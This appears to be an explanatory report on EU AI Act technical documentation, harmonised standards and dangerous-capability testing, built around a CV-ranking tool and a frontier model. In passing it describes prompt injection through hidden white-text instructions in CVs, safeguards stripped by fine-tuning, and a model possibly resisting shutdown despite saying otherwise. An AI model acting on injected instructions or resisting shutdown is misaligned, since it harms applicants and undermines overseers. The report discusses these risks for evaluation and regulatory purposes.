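# Minimum documentation and standardised test suites for high-risk AI

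## What high-risk AI means and what documents and tests are for

A regulator can use minimum documentation and standardised test suites to check an artificial intelligence (AI) product for serious risks. The documentation is a set of records that the developer must keep on what the product is for, how the developer built it, how well it works and where it fails. A test suite is a fixed set of tests with rules for running, scoring and interpreting them. Both ideas also exist outside AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points to food, drugs, cars and airliners as industries where safety rules already rest on tools for assessing new products. The European Union included duties to document and test in its AI Act of 2024, which it amended in 2026.

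### Two meanings of "high risk"

People use "high-risk AI" loosely for two things the Act treats differently. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to Tristan Marcelin in the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026. A system here is a finished product with a use. A general-purpose model is a trained component, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products.

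Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use and sets out two categories. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, credit, policing and employment.

Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that reads applicants' CVs, compares them with the job description or the employer's past hires, scores each person and lists the top five. The European Commission's *Employment* examples class such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision and could disadvantage applicants of one gender or applicants with disabilities. A program that schedules interviews is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and neither is one that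 helps candidates tailor their own CVs, because it operates outside the employer's selection process. The Commission sets out these boundaries in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A developer who thinks that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk must document that assessment and give it to the authorities on request, but this exemption is not available for systems that profile people.

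The second category covers models with no particular intended use. For example, a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, might be able to answer detailed questions about biology and find and exploit flaws in software. A student may use it for homework and a criminal may use it to break into a hospital's network. Commenting on the draft AI Act, Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could cause harm even in a domain that looks low-risk, so regulators need to assess the model as well as the domain.

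The final Act covers such models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative to other models, it cannot by itself be used to determine whether a model could help to make a weapon.

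The law therefore uses training computation as a proxy, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). A common approximation for language models puts training computation at C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, this initial threshold is to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks of capability. Training computation is a first way to identify which developers must test their models, but only the tests can show what those models can do.

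One product can fall under both regimes. If a recruitment firm builds its ranking tool on the frontier model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the model's developer for the model. According to the European Parliament briefing, the rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, whereas those for the ranking tool apply from 2 December 2027 because the 2026 amendment postponed them.

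### Who is involved

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, legislate together. They state duties in general terms, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for specifying the technical details for high-risk systems. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. An employer who uses the ranking tool is a "deployer". National market surveillance authorities usually regulate high-risk systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

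Independent evaluators include private auditors, university researchers, government institutes, and the "notified bodies" that assess certain products before sale. For general-purpose models, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) identifies at least three parties that may run evaluations under the Act: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for the AI Office.

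### From a claim to a decision

Documents and tests let other people check and act on a developer's claim that a product is safe. For the ranking tool, the claim might be that women reach the top five as often as equally qualified men. The developer tests this by running the tool on applications that human assessors have already rated for quality and comparing the results for each group. Applicants can hardly do this themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and therefore to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring.

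The comparison can still mislead if the developer chooses the groups badly. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people, and concluded that it could not have discriminated. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories. A test that broke down results by sex and by race separately would also have found no discrimination. To notice that a group is missing from the comparison, a reader needs a record of which groups the developer compared, on which applications, and with which version of the tool.

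That record belongs in the technical documentation. The provider draws up this file before the system goes on the market, and uses it to show that the system complies with the law, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The file also contains information that no test can supply, above all what the provider intends the tool to be used for. The intended use matters because a test showing that a tool is fair when hiring for warehouse jobs is poor evidence that it is fair when hiring surgeons.

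For the frontier model, the claim might be that a person without training in biology would get no substantial help from it in making a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators break this claim down with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI would contribute. They then test the steps. Shevlane and colleagues say the results should feed into a risk assessment, which informs or binds decisions on training, release and security. A worrying result during training could lead the developer to pause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before release, it could lead the developer to limit access more tightly or not release the model.

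They also proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it uses those capabilities harmfully of its own accord. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. The developer describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards in a model report, which ideally also includes the argument for why release is safe given the results.

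A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have brought it out. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly increase its performance. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing effort and further training to get a model's best performance. A regulator who does not know how much elicitation the testers did can conclude little from a low score.

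The significance of a capability also depends on context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of classification, where a system's skill has different significance in a critical domain such as criminal justice than in a harmless one such as entertainment. An error rate that would be acceptable in film recommendations could, in hiring, deny many applicants an interview.

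### Four kinds of evaluation

A question set, often called a benchmark, puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers against a key. For the frontier model, the questions might be about faults in laboratory procedures. The ranking tool's fixed pile of applications works on the same principle. Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their results can vary between runs. Paskov and colleagues cite work in which results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were noisy across ten runs. Question sets also measure knowledge better than they measure what someone could do with it.

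Agent tasks come closer to testing how a model acts. Evaluators give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line and a deliberately vulnerable computer network, and score what it achieves, for instance whether it retrieves a hidden file.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately look for inputs and situations that make the product do harm. They may try to get the frontier model to answer requests it normally refuses, or give the ranking tool unusual CVs. Testers need not follow a fixed script, so the outcome depends heavily on who they are. Paskov and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document how they found and vetted the experts, and how much access to the model those experts had.

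A human uplift study measures what a model adds to people's own abilities. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model and compare success rates:

uplift = p(success with model) − p(success without model)

Suppose that 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% succeed without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is nearly 9 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Paskov and colleagues warn that a test with too little statistical power can miss a capability that matters.

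Some tests don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, a Google DeepMind game called "Make-me-say" tests manipulation by having the model try to get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

All four methods can measure different properties of a model, and much confusion comes from mistaking a result about one property for a result about another. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and its examples include internet access and running code.

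The frontier model's ability to write a working attack on a piece of software is a capability. Its tendency to do so, whether on request or unasked during another task, is a propensity. Without a network connection, it cannot launch the attack itself, but a user could still copy the code and launch it. The same three factors apply to the ranking tool. It may read CVs accurately but tend to mark down people with career breaks, which does more damage if the employer lets it reject applicants automatically than if it only sorts a list.

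Test results are most often misread when a model refuses a harmful request. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3 for testing how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content without considering that users can cheaply remove the safeguards through further training. The results showed how the model behaved as released, but were weak evidence of the risk it posed in the world.

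Propensity is harder to establish than capability because one success can prove that a model is able to do something, but it takes more than one observation to show that the model tends to do it. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is little guide to how it will act when it has a real chance to prevent shutdown. They expected comprehensive evaluations of this sort to be the hardest to build. Measurement has since advanced. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model for propensities and benchmarks for four of them, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Between systems of similar capability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. That is a good reason to measure both, though risk-taking on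 a benchmark is quite different from a disposition to cause a disaster.

Affordances are the easiest of the three to change. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model's internet access in an afternoon. For the same reason, a test result can go out of date if someone connects the model to new tools after the test.

### Where these practices came from

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model. Its nine sections run from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. They cared most about performance broken down by group and by combinations of groups, and they named employment among the uses with serious effects on people's lives. They did not intend the card to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. The format spread widely,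 and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses some 32,000 model cards.

A model card documents whether a model suits its intended use. By 2023 researchers were also asking what a model might enable that nobody intended. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing general-purpose models for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running). They focused on extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and wanted developers, outside researchers and independent auditors to take part in the testing. They left out structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them.

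In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the programme into one of the first published suites of dangerous-capability tests. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation, and the model's reasoning about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

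Companies began such testing before any law required it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each adopted a policy that ties safeguards to evaluation results, and in spring 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had crossed them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act now requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing.

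The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail and has a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped to lead the drafting, had also co-written Shevlane and colleagues' paper two years earlier.

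## How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider of the CV-ranking tool cannot test for that without knowing which errors to count, on which applications, and how many are too many. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left such details to standards bodies. They applied this policy to toys, lifts and machinery long before AI.

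The method is harder to apply to AI because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, raised this issue, the European Commission (2025) conceded that it "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. An engineer can measure whether a lift's brakes hold, but whether a shortlist treats women fairly depends partly on how one defines fairness.

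### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a Commission request that lists the legal requirements the standard should cover. For high-risk AI, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies the EU recognises. The Act was still a draft then, so the Commission issued an amended request in June 2025.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, public authorities, universities and civil society. European Commission officials also attend as observers. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven officials had registered. It said they explain what the Act means and warn of problems early, but have no vote and do not draft. A finished draft goes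 to a public enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national bodies. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

Publication alone does not give a standard legal effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses the standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried this checklist on all the existing drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

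If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. Suppose a cited standard on datasets told providers how to check that their test applications represent the people who apply for jobs. If the provider of the ranking tool followed that standard, a market surveillance authority that doubted the tool's data would have to show what was wrong with them. Without the presumption, the provider would have to show that the data were good enough.

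The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on logging, for example, gives a provider no presumption of compliance on human oversight. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can use its own methods, but it must then show without the presumption that they meet the Act. Even after a standard is cited, Parliament or a member state can object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

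For some products, standards also determine whether the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Article 43, whose current wording is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a condition for products that contain high-risk AI. To assess such a product itself, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers cannot use this option until such texts exist for every requirement.

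### Late standards and the fallback

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline to deliver the standards. The Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too. In October 2025 their technical boards took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but a flaw that somebody points out in the enquiry can remain in the first published standard.

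Parliament and the Council then postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the duties for recruitment tools and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal text records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

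In recital 2, the European Parliament and Council say that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures have made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the provider of the ranking tool will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

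One is ready. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests, documents and corrects its products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, almost three and a half years after the original request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", which is generous for a standard that covers one of the ten areas the Commission asked for. As of October 2026, JTC 21 was still preparing the other nine:

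| Area still in preparation | Article of the Act | What the legal text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | When a remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | When data are "sufficiently representative" |
| Record keeping | 12 | Which events the system has to log |
| Information for users | 13 | How much a deployer needs in order to interpret the output |
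| Human oversight | 14 | What makes oversight effective |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (three areas) | 15 | What level is "appropriate" |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How an assessor should check the rest |

These nine include everything directly related to the tests. A provider can now look up how to organise its testing department, but it has no cited standard for deciding whether its tool is accurate enough.

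As a fallback for this situation, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself and give them legal force. It may do so if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the matter and none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to ignore because a provider who does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

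Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications on several grounds, including missed deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in early 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 and to consider issuing guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce but creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission justified its choice by arguing that standardisation captures the state of the art and the consensus of industry and society. It probably also had a practical reason, because officials writing the specifications would face the same technical disagreements that have slowed the committee.

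### General-purpose models have a code instead

The process has not begun for the frontier model. Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Unlike meeting a harmonised standard, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies. If the developer reports that the model offers novices no substantial help with pathogens, the AI Office can question the tests without first having to overcome such a presumption. A developer that does not adhere to the code has to show the Commission another adequate means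 of compliance.

Common specifications cannot fill this gap either. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt them only after it has requested a standard, so until it makes a request there can be neither a standard nor common specifications.

The lack of an agreed specification may do little harm for now, given how long the high-risk standards have taken. A regulator that cannot yet tell a good dangerous-capability test from a poor one has reason not to presume that developers who pass such a test comply with the law. But developers have less certainty as a result, and outsiders have no specification to hold them to.

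### A procedure or a score

A process standard requires a company to have a procedure for testing, while a performance standard requires it to reach a particular score on a particular test. For the ranking tool, a process standard might require the provider to choose its fairness measure before testing, justify the choice, test every relevant group, record the results and name the person who approves them.

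American agencies wrote a number of that kind into their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The measure is a simple ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Anyone with the data can check in a minute whether the tool meets the threshold. If it shortlists 20 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.7, which is below the threshold. If it shortlists 17 women instead, the ratio is 0.85, which is above it.

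EN 18286 is a process standard because Article 17 of the Act requires a management system. The Act's testing requirement, in Article 9, also focuses on process. Providers must set their own metrics and thresholds, suited to the high-risk system's purpose, before they test the system against them.

Committees have further reasons to avoid setting numerical thresholds. JTC 21's standards have to serve many industries, and no single accuracy figure suits a tool that ranks CVs, one that marks exams and one that assesses credit. Drafting is also slow enough for a threshold to go out of date. The Commission sent its request two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and a score that looked demanding for a language model then would have been trivial by the time the first standard took effect. Standards bodies also work by consensus, and competitors will more readily agree to test for bias than accept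 a limit that some of their products would fail.

It is also unclear whether a committee should set such a limit at all. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. A committee that accepts a ratio of 0.8 but rejects 0.79 is deciding how much unequal treatment the law will tolerate. If it prescribes only a procedure, it avoids making that decision openly and usually leaves it to the provider.

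The main argument for performance standards is that a company can follow every step of a testing procedure, document it fully and still sell a tool that discriminates. Two companies can also both comply while using thresholds so different that nobody can compare their products. A clear target may also cost a small firm less than an elaborate management system. The Commission's checklist is partly in line with this view, because it calls for tests to be reproducible and for requirements to apply to the product instead of the company. The Commission also declined to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, in place of a new European one. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

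However, a precise number can still be wrong. The four-fifths ratio doesn't account for qualifications. If the women who apply for a job are on average better qualified than the men, a tool can shortlist both at the same rate while scoring women lower than equally qualified men. A fixed score also gives developers a reason to improve the score without improving the product. Choosing the right number is even harder for dangerous capabilities, because there is no long record of accidents to help determine what result is safe.

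A workable middle position is for a standard to fix how something is measured without fixing the pass mark. The standard would specify which groups to compare, the minimum sample size, and how to calculate and report uncertainty. Authorities could then compare results across providers and openly set thresholds themselves where they had grounds to. This seems the better choice for the frontier model, because nobody can yet defend an exact limit on how much help a model may give a novice biologist. If two laboratories measured that help in the same way, they could at least find out whether they disagree about how much the model gives.

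### The American approach

The United States has no counterpart to the presumption of conformity for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is close to a process standard. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A later document, NIST AI 800-2, deals more directly with testing and covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Because the guidance is voluntary, NIST can revise it without a request, a citation or an amendment to a statute, and ignoring it does not in itself break any federal rule.

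The White House has recently added deadlines. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

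Awkwardly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could also confirm that a company has a team and a sign-off procedure without learning much about what its models can do, because internal controls concern process. Still, if the companies keep to the timetable, minimum standards for internal controls at leading American developers will exist within months, while the EU has yet to ask anyone to write a standard for their models. The EU's advantage is that its duties are legally binding, whereas a company that abandons the Accord's voluntary commitments risks its reputation and its relations with the government more than a fine.

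### The dispute over who writes the standards

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of those represented American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made up 9% of the membership.

The Commission has cited a different figure. In a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results are hard to reconcile, though they may measure different things. The campaigners counted members of the committee, whereas the questionnaire concerned its working groups, and a self-employed consultant might well tick "independent". Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's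 online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

The Commission also defends industry's large role, arguing that turning law into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It points out that it funds organisations to represent other interests, with an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, across all fields of standardisation. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Most charities cannot afford to pay someone to attend meetings for three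 years, as a large company can.

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release the minutes and working documents. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes. It also said that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

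Under that position, apart from commenting in the enquiry, the public can read the rules only after they have become difficult to change. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the reply at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she called for a meeting to explore whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises her decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still made suggestions for greater openness, which the Commission does not have to follow, and publicised them on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around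 development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Nobody has yet asked a committee to write standards for general-purpose models. Paskov and colleagues proposed giving this work to a taskforce on evaluation standards, which would sit within the bodies created by the AI Act and concentrate on how to test models with systemic risk. It would promote four qualities in a test: internal validity (the result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in its design), external validity (the result holds outside the test), reproducibility, and portability (different evaluators can run the test in different settings). Developers would commit to supporting the taskforce's work.

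A standing group of specialists could revise a test protocol much faster than JTC 21 can revise a standard, and public bodies would be answerable for it. The taskforce would still face concerns about influence, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. It would therefore need the same disclosures of employers and clients that campaigners have sought from JTC 21. It also could not grant a presumption of conformity. For its protocols to become a harmonised standard, the Commission would still have to send the request, which it had not done by October 2026.

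## What the minimum documentation must contain

Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points, so the provider of a high-risk system can find out what to document without a harmonised standard. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date after the system goes on the market. Parliament and the Council left Annex IV unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission can revise the annex as the technology develops.

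### The nine points for the ranking tool

Suppose a firm with 60 employees built the ranking tool on another company's frontier model and sells it to employers in France and Germany. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* starts with a general description. The firm would state that version 3.2 ranks applicants for office jobs, replaces version 3.1, runs as a web service and takes CVs from the employer's recruitment database. It would also describe the recruiter's screen and include the instructions for use. Each item applies only where relevant, so a web service needs no exterior photographs.

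Point 2 is the longest and covers how the firm built and tested the tool. The firm must describe any third-party pre-trained model it used and how it modified that model. It must also explain what it designed the tool to optimise for, which may be the most revealing entry in the file. A tool trained to predict whom employers hired in the past will learn those employers' preferences, including their prejudices, while one trained on independent assessors' ratings will learn the assessors' preferences. The firm therefore has to record where its past applications came from and how it selected, cleaned and labelled them.

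The same point covers trade-offs, human oversight, planned changes and cybersecurity. The firm might record that it accepted slightly lower overall accuracy to narrow the gap between men and women, and that it plans to retrain the tool every quarter. Under cybersecurity, it might describe its defence against applicants who hide instructions in white text on a CV telling the model to rank them first. The firm must also include its testing procedures, test data, metrics and logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

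Under point 3, the firm describes the tool's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups and any harmful outcomes the firm can foresee. The firm might report that the tool ranks people with foreign qualifications less reliably, or marks down people with career breaks. It would also specify the input, for example CVs in French, German or English.

Point 4 requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate. This matters because accuracy can be misleading. If only 5 of every 100 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is 95% accurate. The firm would do better to report the share of suitable applicants that the tool shortlists, separately for each group.

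Point 5 is a description of the risk management system. If the tool might mark down mothers returning to work, the firm would record how likely and serious it judged that risk to be, what it changed, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Point 6 is a history of changes to the tool. Without it, an authority investigating a 2029 complaint could not tell whether the 2027 tests still applied to the product in use.

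Under point 7, the provider lists the harmonised standards it has applied and describes in detail how it met any requirement for which it applied no standard. At the moment the list could have only one entry, EN 18286, so the provider would have to describe its own solutions for accuracy, data, human oversight and the rest, which makes the file longer. Point 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the law.

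Point 9 requires the firm to include a plan for monitoring the system after it is sold. The firm might commit to collecting shortlisting rates from employers every three months and investigating any large gap. The amending regulation of July 2026 gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for this plan. If the Commission publishes it on that date, providers of recruitment tools will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

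### Setting the threshold before the test

Article 9 makes providers set their metrics and thresholds before they test. It also requires the thresholds to be "probabilistic", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*. Providers can test at any stage of development but must test before the system goes on the market.

The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. A sensible reading is a limit that takes chance into account. The firm could decide in advance that the tool must not shortlist suitable women at a rate more than 5 percentage points below the rate for suitable men, and that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above that limit:

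d = p(suitable woman shortlisted) − p(suitable man shortlisted)

pass if d − 1.96 × SE(d) > −0.05

SE(d) is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another. Suppose the firm tests 400 suitable women and 400 suitable men, and the tool shortlists 78% of the women and 80% of the men. The gap is 2 points, but the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the interval reaches down to −7.6 points and the tool fails. With 4,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would reach down to −3.8 points and the tool would pass. This kind of threshold gives a firm a reason to collect enough data. If the firm looked only at the raw gap, a tool could pass a small test by chance.

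A firm should choose its fairness measure before testing, because there are many measures and it could otherwise report only the one on which its tool does best. Suppose a biased tool has a 10% chance of passing any one measure by luck. If the firm tries ten independent measures, the chance that the tool passes at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The rule is hard to enforce. Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed, but the firm does not have to deposit its threshold with anyone before it runs the test. An authority that opens the file two years later largely has to trust the date it finds there. Clinical researchers addressed a similar problem by registering trials publicly in advance. A sealed registration with the market surveillance authority would cost very little.

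Testing for some kinds of discrimination also requires sensitive data. To compare ethnic groups, for example, the firm must know or estimate which applicants belong to each group. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows providers to process such data exceptionally when they need it to detect or correct bias and other data would not be enough. The firm must record why the processing was strictly necessary, restrict access to the data, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

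### Who keeps the file and who may read it

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep the file, its quality management records and its declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small software firms often disappear within ten years, so each member state has to decide how authorities can still obtain the file if a provider goes bankrupt.

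Article 11 names two kinds of reader, national authorities and notified bodies. Recruitment tools do not need a notified body, because the Act lets their providers assess compliance themselves. The firm could therefore sell the ranking tool for years without anyone outside the company reading the file.

The 2026 amendment lets other public bodies, such as an equality body that suspects the tool of discriminating, obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. The authority must request it from the provider where necessary, and the equality body is entitled to a machine-readable copy in accessible language. If the developer of the frontier model sold the ranking tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead of the national authority. The Office could then order access to the system, inspect the developer's premises in the EU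 and copy its records.

Employers get a much shorter document, the instructions for use, which must include the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the tool's performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". Rejected applicants have no right under these provisions to see the technical file.

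A company can also become a provider by turning somebody else's product into a high-risk system. For example, an employer that converts a general document-sorting program into a CV ranker takes on the duties of a provider. The original developer must then supply enough documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Most software companies will presumably add this restriction to their terms, and the employer would then have to document a product it did not build.

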